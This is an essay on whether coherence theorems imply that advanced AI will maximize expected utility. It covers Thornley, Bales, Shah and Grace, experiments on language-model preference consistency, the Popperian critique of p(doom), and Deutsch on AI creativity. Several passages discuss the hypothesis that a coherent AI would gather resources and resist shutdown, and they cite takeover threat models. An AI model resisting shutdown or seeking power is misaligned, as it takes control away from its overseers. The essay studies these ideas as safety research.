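Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to exchange any of the three for one it likes better. It starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but three cents less, and it would accept the same trades again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like this to argue that such preferences are irrational. An agent with these preferences can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

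A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that was better in some way it cares about and worse in none. Here, the agent could have kept A. The coherence argument has two premises:

1. According to certain theorems, an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.

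If both are true, advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility, whether or not it does the calculation. Writers on AI risk often add that such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) asks why a machine would care about a formula just because it is popular with academics. His answer relies on several theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

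- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B to the gamble when C is likely enough.

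Leonard Savage's theorem is similar but also derives the agent's probabilities from its choices, and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is another of this kind. None of the three involves a loss to the agent. Dutch book arguments do, but they, like Cox's theorem, are about credences and allow any preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. It shows that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

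### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise, mainly because none shows that preferences must be complete. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom forbids.

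An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money. It might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. But its preferences don't require either trade, as circular preferences would. It can avoid the loss by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. Thornley showed that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference if it knows what trades are coming and its definite preferences are transitive.

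Yudkowsky replied that a money pump against circular preferences, another against gaps in preferences, and the complete class theorem together form a coherence theorem. However, Thornley's rule stops the pump against gaps. The other pump rules out only circular preferences, but the complete class theorem requires transitivity, which is a stronger condition.

Other commenters gave a better defence, arguing that decision theory is about what an agent does, and that an agent following Thornley's rule will increasingly look as if it had complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as though the album were worth at least as much. One commenter compared this to picking a utility function at random and then sticking to it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought leaving out the condition was harmless, since nobody lists every assumption when putting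 a theorem into plain English.

Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, and the omission matters because completeness is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Completeness also matters for safety, because an AI that is indifferent between running and being shut down would resist shutdown for any small gain, whereas one with a preferential gap might not. Thornley hopes to train AI systems to have such gaps, and he thinks MIRI overlooked this approach because it took completeness for granted. But if agents fill in their gaps as they make choices, as the commenters suggest, that could also be a problem for his plan.

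### How much it costs to be exploitable

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is just to predict behaviour. He finds the gap in the argument at the continuity axiom instead. Suppose an agent would pay a cent to avoid any chance of some outcome C, however small. This agent violates continuity, and it will pay as much to remove a 0.01% risk of C as a 10% risk. That may be foolish, but the cent buys a lower risk of C, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. An AI that gave infinite weight to some kind of suffering could behave this way.

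Bales also doubts the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid such losses. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's own preferences can be consistent. Boards have presumably kept majority voting because nobody exploits these cycles in practice, or because voting has other advantages.

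Someone could pump money out of an AI only if they found a cycle in its preferences and had the right goods to trade. Lying to the AI would usually be easier, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against lies. Exact expected utility calculations are also intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, and developers could put the effort of satisfying the axioms into something else, such as making the AI better at understanding the stock market. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often encounters, but may not get it very close.

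### Whether the conclusion rules anything out

Shah had raised a different objection in 2018, which applies even if both premises are true. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Even an agent that pays to make a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with may be maximizing a function that values an apple more at three o'clock than at one. Describing an AI as an expected utility maximizer therefore predicts nothing about its behaviour unless we also know something about its utility function.

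Shah also asked people to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI could foresee everything. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But in that world the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity, and it would be very odd if ranking its options consistently were enough to show that an AI will take over the world.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains what that connection might be. She argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that what matters is whether an agent's actions fit its actual preferences.

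In her example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. One could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal, but if the bot is trying to get a good membership and save money, it or its makers have a reason to correct it. The corrected bot will probably be better at shopping, rather than one that values that exact series of purchases. It will also waste less, and so achieve its aims more effectively.

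AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace mostly wrote, gives four conditions for this pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for it to matter, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, but she notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

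Yudkowsky replied to Shah that grading AI systems on results during training will weed out strategies that run in circles. This is probably true of much current training, in which developers reward models for completing tasks. But the argument then depends on how people train AI, and the theorems add little to it. Shah accepts that there are good arguments of this sort. Researchers can measure whether training has made AI systems more coherent.

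### What language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. In most experiments they put each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula fitted the model's choices as well as possible:

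P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ, the cumulative bell curve, gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to consistent.

Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for choices made by tossing a coin. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

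These results show a great deal of order, though less than the theorems require. There are about 20.7 million possible sets of three among 500 outcomes, so even a 1% rate of circular preferences would mean about 200,000 circles, and one is enough for a money pump. Many of the random sets are also easy to rank because they mix trivial gifts with disasters.

Critics objected that the order of the options often mattered more than their content. When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

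This is a good answer to the claim that the choices are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. An indifferent model would take the money as soon as the offer rose slightly above $3,000, whereas a model with a preferential gap would keep answering "A" over a range of prices. Three prices are too few to tell which kind of model this is. The experiment may therefore have found the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley described.

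In one respect, larger models moved towards a human failing. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to 60 months later, they increasingly discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people do. An agent discounts this way if, for example, it values a sum due in t months at the sum divided by (1 + 0.1t). It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470 to it now, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. This exposes it to another money pump, because it would pay a little now to swap the earlier payment for the later one, and a year later it would pay to swap back.

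### Later tests of consistency

*Incoherent Values?* made the choices harder. It turned each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into seven versions, ordered from worst to best. In one series, the versions range from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Models ranked two versions of the same outcome correctly 97.3% of the time. The models then chose between each version in a series and the same alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves, but on average the models met this standard only 59.5% of the time.

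Some of these failures may be noise. In the alligator example, the researchers asked about each rung 20 times. If a model's true chance of choosing the ladder option rose from 40% on one rung to 50% on the next, the results would show a fall about one time in five. But noise doesn't obviously explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.1% and 76.0% in two configurations. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and 41.3%, worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 74.3% and 54.1%. A version of GLM-4.5 without the later training to act as an assistant scored 10.1%. Letting models reason before answering generally raised their scores. Training and reasoning therefore seem to matter more for consistency than size alone.

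Other researchers have questioned whether a model has one set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages or put them in the middle of software work. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's deployment context reshapes its preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Such a model would resemble the board of Alice, Bob and Carol. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also reports that no single stable scale of dollar values reproduces the numerical ratings models give.

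Even a consistent set of answers may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models the same task twice, once with the promise that success would bring about an outcome they had ranked high, and once with the same promise about an outcome they had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which promise had been made compared the work in 8,400 pairs. The fitted utilities had predicted more than 85% of the choices held back from the fitting, but the promise of a preferred outcome didn't lead the models to do better work. Similarly, a person who says they would love a holiday in Rome but works no harder to win one may not want it very much.

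Beliefs need separate tests. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving models huge numbers of synthetic problems and checking whether their probabilities and choices are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. One could test Bayesian updating in the same way, by asking a model separately for its prior, the likelihood ratio of the evidence and its posterior, and checking whether the three fit together. The questions would have to be unfamiliar, since a model can solve a textbook problem by applying the formula without reasoning that way elsewhere. *Revealed Rationality* also warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible prior and terrible goals.

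### Whether AI fails consistently

The coherence argument makes people expect a misaligned AI to pursue the wrong goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how steady the mistakes of current models are. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 if every mistake is consistent to 1 if none is.

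Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same science question were more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

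But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.15. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the larger model's variance is half as large. Developers can also reduce variance by averaging. The average of ten independent attempts by the larger model would have a variance of 0.015, and incoherence would drop to 23%. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts does reduce incoherence. Averaging leaves the consistent part of the error, which is the part that concerns people worried about misaligned goals. It also helps less when an AI takes an action that nobody can undo.

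Inconsistent answers to an exam question are also weak evidence about goals, because a student who guesses differently each time may still very much want to pass.

### Dangerous without being coherent

Today's language models rank very different outcomes sensibly, but they contradict themselves on close comparisons, and their rankings shift with the setting. This undermines arguments that treat a future AI as an expected utility maximizer simply because it is capable. In particular, the theorems do not imply that such an AI would have one fixed goal and protect it from change.

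An AI that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can still be dangerous. Humans regularly violate them and have still driven other species to extinction, and a board whose votes produce cyclic preferences can still ruin a competitor. An AI needs only enough consistency to carry out a harmful plan. Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe require systems that make plans and understand power, but not ones that maximize expected utility. Thornley also says that agents that don't fit the theory can be dangerous.

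The case for worrying about goal-seeking AI therefore depends on what developers reward. They want agents that finish long tasks, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work won't finish them, so they have a strong reason to make agents pursue results more consistently, as Grace and Yudkowsky expected. Researchers have to study the systems themselves to learn how far this consistency will extend beyond the tasks in training and which goals it will serve.

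## The Popperian objection to probabilities for AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on AI risk probabilities because nobody has a reliable way to estimate them. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) go further. They hold that evidence can't make a theory more probable and that nobody can forecast future discoveries, so a p(doom) would be meaningless however much data went into it. Some of them also believe that today's kinds of AI can't create new explanations and therefore won't become the machines people fear, but this could be wrong even if Popper was right about probability.

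### Conjecture and criticism

Popper's philosophy, critical rationalism, rejects induction, the supposed process of deriving general rules from particular observations. However many white swans someone has seen, the next may be black, and a single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white. Velthoven and Marcus (2024) explain in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* that, for Popper, people start with a guess, which can come from anywhere, then look for mistakes in it by testing it and arguing about it, and replace it when they find a better one.

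Yudkowsky's 2003 page on Bayes' theorem attributes to Popper the idea that theories can be definitely falsified but never definitely confirmed. In *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, an early LessWrong dispute, a Popperian complained that this was a myth, because Popper thought refutations were fallible too, as when someone who reports a black swan has seen some other bird.

Popper also stressed that a theory which says more is less probable. "All swans are white" can't be more probable than "all swans in Austria are white", because there are more ways for it to be false. People break this rule in the Linda problem. Scientists want informative theories, so Popper concluded that they can't be aiming for high probability.

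Bayesians can agree that high probability isn't the only aim, since nobody would swap a theory of gravity for the safer claim that things sometimes fall. They can also explain why bold theories gain so much support when their predictions come true. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than two-headed. Twenty heads in a row are about a million times as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so the odds become about 1,000 to 1 that the coin is two-headed. The two-headed theory gains so much because it ruled out every other sequence.

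According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020), much of Popper's opposition came from his belief that a universal law has a prior probability of zero. If each swan independently has a 99% chance of being white, the chance that 1,000 swans are all white is about 0.004%, and for infinitely many swans it is zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero. But the swans' colours needn't be independent. A Bayesian can give the law itself a small positive prior, as Solomonoff did for every computer program, and each white swan observed will then raise the law's probability.

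*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) argues that this doesn't help, because the evidence also raises the probability of perverse rivals, such as the theory that every swan seen until today is white and all the others are black. That theory and "all swans are white" both imply everything observed so far, so the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio never changes. Solomonoff's predictor assigns a higher probability to a simple pattern than to one that changes tomorrow only because the simple pattern had a higher prior probability. Popperians are therefore right that Bayes' theorem doesn't justify expecting the future to resemble the past, and Bayesians have to put that expectation into the prior.

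The Popperian on LessWrong asked what the difference was between evidence that supports a theory and evidence that is merely consistent with it. Bayesians answer that supporting evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, tries to make this look absurd with an argument that Velthoven and Marcus retell. "All swans are white" is equivalent to "nothing that isn't white is a swan", so if a white swan supports the first statement, a red pen should too.

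A Bayesian can accept that the pen gives some support and work out how little. Suppose that if the theory is false, one swan in ten isn't white. Finding that a randomly chosen swan is white then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A randomly chosen object that isn't white will almost certainly not be a swan even if the theory is false, so finding a pen gives a ratio barely above 1.

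According to *Problems with Popper* (2012), Popper himself saw a contradiction when evidence supports a claim that is still more likely false than true. One example is a positive mammogram, which is evidence of cancer even though the patient probably doesn't have it. Bayesians see no contradiction here, because a low prior probability can outweigh strong evidence.

### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, tried to show that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. Let h be the hypothesis and e the evidence. Then h is logically equivalent to "h or e" and "h or not e" taken together. Learning e makes "h or e" certain, because "h or e" follows from e. The statement "h or not e" is the least that must be added to e to get h, so Popper and Miller took it to be the part of h that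 goes beyond e.

"h or not e" is false only if e is true and h is false. Its probability before the evidence is therefore

P(h or not e) = 1 − P(e) × (1 − P(h|e))

Once e is known to be true, "h or not e" is true only if h is, so its probability becomes P(h|e). The fall is

1 − P(e) × (1 − P(h|e)) − P(h|e) = (1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e))

This is positive unless e was already certain or e makes h certain. In the mammogram problem, h is that a woman has cancer and e is that she tests positive:

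| Statement | Before the test | After a positive result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| h or e: she has cancer or tests positive | 10.5% | 100% | +89.5 |
| h or not e: she has cancer or tests negative | 90.5% | 7.8% | −82.7 |
| h: she has cancer | 1% | 7.8% | +6.8 |

The changes in the first two rows add up to the change in the third. Popper and Miller concluded that h becomes more probable only because e implies "h or e", and that e counts against everything else in h. If so, probability theory contains no induction.

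Nobody disputes the algebra; *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* objects that the proof depends on treating "h or not e" as the part of h that goes beyond e. When critics raised this, Popper and Miller answered that finding a better definition was a problem for people who believe in induction. But their definition gives odd results. The probability of "She has cancer or tests negative" started at 90.5%, mainly because nearly 90% of women test negative, and fell because this woman tested positive. That statement has little to do with what a doctor wants to learn from the test.

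*Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* criticizes the treatment of "h or e". Although e logically implies "h or e", it doesn't follow that all the support e gives it is purely deductive.

A forecaster has an even simpler reply. In Aumann's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything. After one head, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Popper and Miller's result holds here too, since the probability of "the next toss is heads or the first was tails" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. But a person betting on the next toss cares only about the chance of heads, which has risen even though the first toss doesn't logically imply anything about the second. This is all most Bayesians mean by learning from experience, and the proof gives them no reason to stop learning this way.

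Some statisticians still take the argument seriously. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) accepts that the Bayesian probability of "h or not e" always falls when e is observed, treats this as undesirable, and offers a non-Bayesian method in which support for the statement can rise for some hypotheses. But the 1983 proof fails as an objection to stating a p(doom).

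### Whether anyone can forecast the growth of knowledge

Another of Popper's arguments, which applies to AI more directly, is that if we could predict today what scientists will discover in ten years, we would already have discovered it. Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, extends this argument to everything that depends on new knowledge. Since that includes most of the long-term future, he regards probabilities for it as prophecy expressed in numbers.

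Hall has applied the argument to *AI 2027* in a long series of videos. *AI 2027* extends current trends into a period when, by its own account, AI will transform research. Hall therefore thinks it is trying to forecast what future research will discover, which in his view nobody can do. Popperians who share this view add that admitting the dates may be wrong doesn't help, because it still assumes that the events will happen sooner or later. Velthoven and Marcus use Bertrand Russell's chicken to illustrate the danger of trusting a pattern. The farmer feeds the chicken every day, so it expects food whenever he appears, until the day he kills it. The chicken lacked an explanation of why he was feeding it.

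This is a good warning, but Popper's argument proves less than Deutsch and Hall want. Predicting the content of a discovery amounts to making it, but people can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. In September 2025 the vice chancellor of a Swedish university asked the mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As Häggström (2026) recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, he said he would bet on AI. He was right, although he knew none of the proof. Investors, governments and research funders make predictions of this kind all the time, and some are better at it than others.

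The same problem also shows how quickly a discovery can overturn a sensible assessment. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but, according to Anthropic, raised that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, but it was proved about three months later.

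Deutsch's argument also makes it harder to be confident that AI will turn out well. If nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, nobody can know that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far away, or that people will find ways to control it in time. Deutsch could reply that he is only criticizing a bad theory of how to build AGI, not making a forecast. That is fair, but anyone who uses his criticism to reassure people about AI is making a forecast.

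### Masrani and Chugg on made-up numbers

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, have applied Popper's ideas to the probabilities that effective altruists and rationalists use. Both accept some uses of probability. Masrani worked on Bayesian methods in machine learning. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one of a series of public letters to a correspondent, Mauricio, he calls these methods superior to frequentist ones in many ways. He objects to numbers that come from neither data nor a simulation.

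His example is Toby Ord's starting point in *The Precipice*, that experts see roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert, and that the chance is 0.00001%. Someone in the audience then shouts that the true figure is over a thousand times greater than one half, which is too large to be a probability. Masrani's point is that people can defend any number in this way, and that they learn nothing from the exchange because the numbers have replaced arguments.

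Mauricio replied that the probabilities given by Tetlock's superforecasters had proved more accurate than chance and than those of intelligence analysts with classified information. He argued that if their personal estimates match how often the predicted events happen, such estimates can't just be feelings. Masrani responded that superforecasters rarely use Bayes' theorem. Tim Minto, one of the best, made hundreds of updates without using it once. Masrani thought superforecasters do well because they keep looking for errors in their own ideas, as Popper recommended.

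That may well explain how superforecasters think, but it doesn't answer Mauricio. Minto's forecasts were still numerical degrees of belief about one-off events, and people could test them and rely on them. Masrani has a stronger case that the existence of good forecasters doesn't justify Ord's figure. The forecasters succeeded on short-range questions, and Ord was reporting experts' opinions rather than forecasts by people with a track record.

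Chugg and Masrani also think a bare number leaves out what people most need to know. They quote the forecaster Michael Story, who wrote that someone worried about a new disease wants to know how it is likely to spread and how to prevent it, not only how many cases to expect. A government likewise can't learn from a p(doom) which precautions would help.

Liron Shapira, a committed Bayesian who debated them on his own podcast, *Doom Debates*, thinks the two philosophies are closer than Popperians suppose. He says he keeps many hypotheses in mind at once and weights their predictions by probability, so he never has to switch suddenly from one belief to another. He also holds that Solomonoff induction produces knowledge by ruling out hypotheses.

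Popperians have a good answer to this. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every computable hypothesis, whereas a person has to think of them. Suppose a physicist in 1900 had divided all their credence among three theories of the ether, the supposed medium for light. Experiments could have shifted credence among the three, but updating would never have produced relativity, which was not on the list. Reserving 5% for "none of these" would have helped only a little, because the physicist couldn't have calculated how likely an experimental result was under a theory nobody had thought of. Bayes' theorem is a way to compare hypotheses, not to come up with them, and as Einstein wrote to Popper, a theory "can only be invented". A p(doom) has the same weakness, because it can only reflect the dangers and remedies that someone has imagined.

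### Deciding without probabilities

Mauricio's other reply was that people have to act and need some way to weigh the possible results. Masrani quotes a scene in which Scott Alexander makes this point. NASA tells the president that a saucer-shaped craft will land in the United States within a day. The president answers every suggestion by saying he has no model of alien visits and can't know whether it would help. A real president would probably alert the military but not the banana plantations, and Alexander thinks this implies a judgment that the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

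Masrani thinks the president would reach the decision by criticism. He recommends this procedure:

1. Think of possible actions, and of reasons why each would turn out well.
2. Criticize each one as hard as possible, and get other people to do the same.
3. Repeat both steps for as long as the importance of the decision warrants.
4. Take the action that best survives. If more than one does, keep going.

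The main advantage is that people look for new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could work part time, take a leave of absence or change whatever was making him unhappy, rather than weighing quitting against staying. An expected utility calculation compares the options someone puts into it, and the best option may not be among them.

Masrani still allows such calculations as one form of criticism. He thinks they work well in a game like Go, where the moves and the goal are clear and a program can play any number of games. He argues that people can't make every decision this way, because they must first decide which options, probabilities and values to use. If every decision needed a calculation, these earlier ones would need their own calculations, and so on forever. Mauricio suggested that evolution gives people a starting point,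 and Masrani accepted that this would stop the regress.

His method gives no way to choose when serious criticisms survive on both sides. Suppose a company wants to release a powerful AI model. One critic says that the model might help someone build a weapon, and another that a delay would hold up medical research. Both are right, and further argument may not refute either. The company has to judge how likely each result is and how much it matters, as the president does when he dismisses the banana plantations in a second. Other LessWrong readers asked the Popperian a related question, how anyone knows which criticisms are valid. He answered that standards of criticism are also guesses, which people can criticize and improve. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide by a deadline.

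However, the president can decide without a precise probability. If an alert costs $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of damage in an attack, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. Mauricio is right that decisions need weights, but these can often be very rough, and a choice shows only whether the chooser thinks the probability is above or below a threshold.

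Rejecting p(doom) also doesn't require ignoring the danger. Masrani wrote that he cares about the risks of AI and thinks people need to act. He had first decided to do nothing, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticized that decision.

### Whether AI creates explanatory knowledge

Deutsch's best-known claim about AI, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that current AI can't invent explanations that weren't in anything it has observed. He thinks people can, and that this makes them universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Velthoven and Marcus argue similarly that AI systems learn patterns from data, a process that Popper said could not produce knowledge. They conclude that AI can assist scientists as a calculator does but can't formulate new scientific explanations.

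Deutsch therefore thinks that building AGI will take a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people create explanations. He has compared expecting AGI without that breakthrough to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. In Colwell's *David Deutsch* (2025), a December interview in The Spectator, he said that the field was nowhere near AGI and that large language models were not the way to get there. Some of his followers add that a true AGI would be a person, and that a mind with better explanations than ours would have better morals too. The claim about morals is doubtful even if Deutsch is right about creativity, since a person can understand perfectly well why others condemn an act and do it anyway.

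The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest test his claim about current AI has faced, because there were no existing proofs to copy. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and checked line by line by computer. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of smaller results had come earlier.

In *Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with Hall, Deutsch said that mathematical knowledge is conjectural like any other and that people find it in the same way. If he is right, a new proof of a famous theorem is new knowledge of the ordinary kind, and a Popperian can't dismiss it as only a long calculation. An AI that proposes a step, learns from a proof checker that the step fails and tries another is doing something very like conjecture and refutation, whatever method its developers used to train it.

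People have offered several reasons to discount the achievement. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This limits what the proof shows about AI working alone. But Andrew Wiles didn't pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody doubts that he was creative in proving it. Less than a week after the news, Häggström met a researcher who argued that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any mathematicians have done so either, and Häggström called the researcher's argument moving the goalposts.

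Another objection is that the proof gives people no insight. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. Hullman (2026) explores the same tension in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, citing the mathematician William Thurston's view that research succeeds when it helps people think more clearly. Neither argument is specifically Popperian, though both fit Deutsch's emphasis on explanation. They raise a serious worry about what mathematicians will gain from such proofs. But they are about human understanding, and Popper held that a table of logarithms printed by a computer contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. A proof checker can't settle the harder question of whether Claude found an explanation of why the hypothesis is true or only a correct proof of it.

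Deutsch and Hall do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 proofs, but Deutsch had already agreed to a test. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. He thinks choosing one's own motives and problems distinguishes human thinking.

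No AI has passed this test. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist posted a paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to present a quantum theory of gravity, and Altman shared it. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper came nowhere close to one. With the help of a team of Claude agents, he listed 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. The paper overcame one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim pointed out that physics has nothing like the software that checks mathematical proofs. Current AI may do best where it can get quick, decisive criticism, which is roughly what a Popperian would expect.

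The part of Altman's test about motives is weaker than the part about physics. A language model is trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of why they chose their problems, so it could write a convincing one whether or not it was true. An AI that repeatedly chose good problems without being assigned any would be better evidence.

Deutsch may still be right that current systems lack something, but the claim that they only rearrange what people already know no longer looks tenable for mathematics. Dropping it would strengthen his argument about forecasting, because if AI systems can make discoveries faster than people do, the future depends even more on knowledge that nobody has yet. That is a reason to distrust both anyone's precise p(doom) and Deutsch's confidence that AGI is nowhere near.

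## Postrationalism and the reassessment of intuition

Popperians think probability is the wrong measure of a theory. David Chapman, the former AI researcher who argued that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic, has a milder complaint. He wants schools to teach probability but considers it a small part of good thinking. In 2013 he and Scott Alexander argued about how large a part it is.

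### The 2013 exchange between Chapman and Alexander

On his website, Meaningness, Chapman began by discussing a video in which Julia Galef, a co-founder of CFAR, explained how Bayes' theorem had changed her thinking. She admitted that people can rarely apply the formula in daily life. Chapman took her advice to be that people should be less sure of their beliefs, especially after seeing evidence against them. He thought this was common sense and couldn't see what the formula added. He also worried that the formula made people overconfident by leading them to think mathematics had justified their beliefs.

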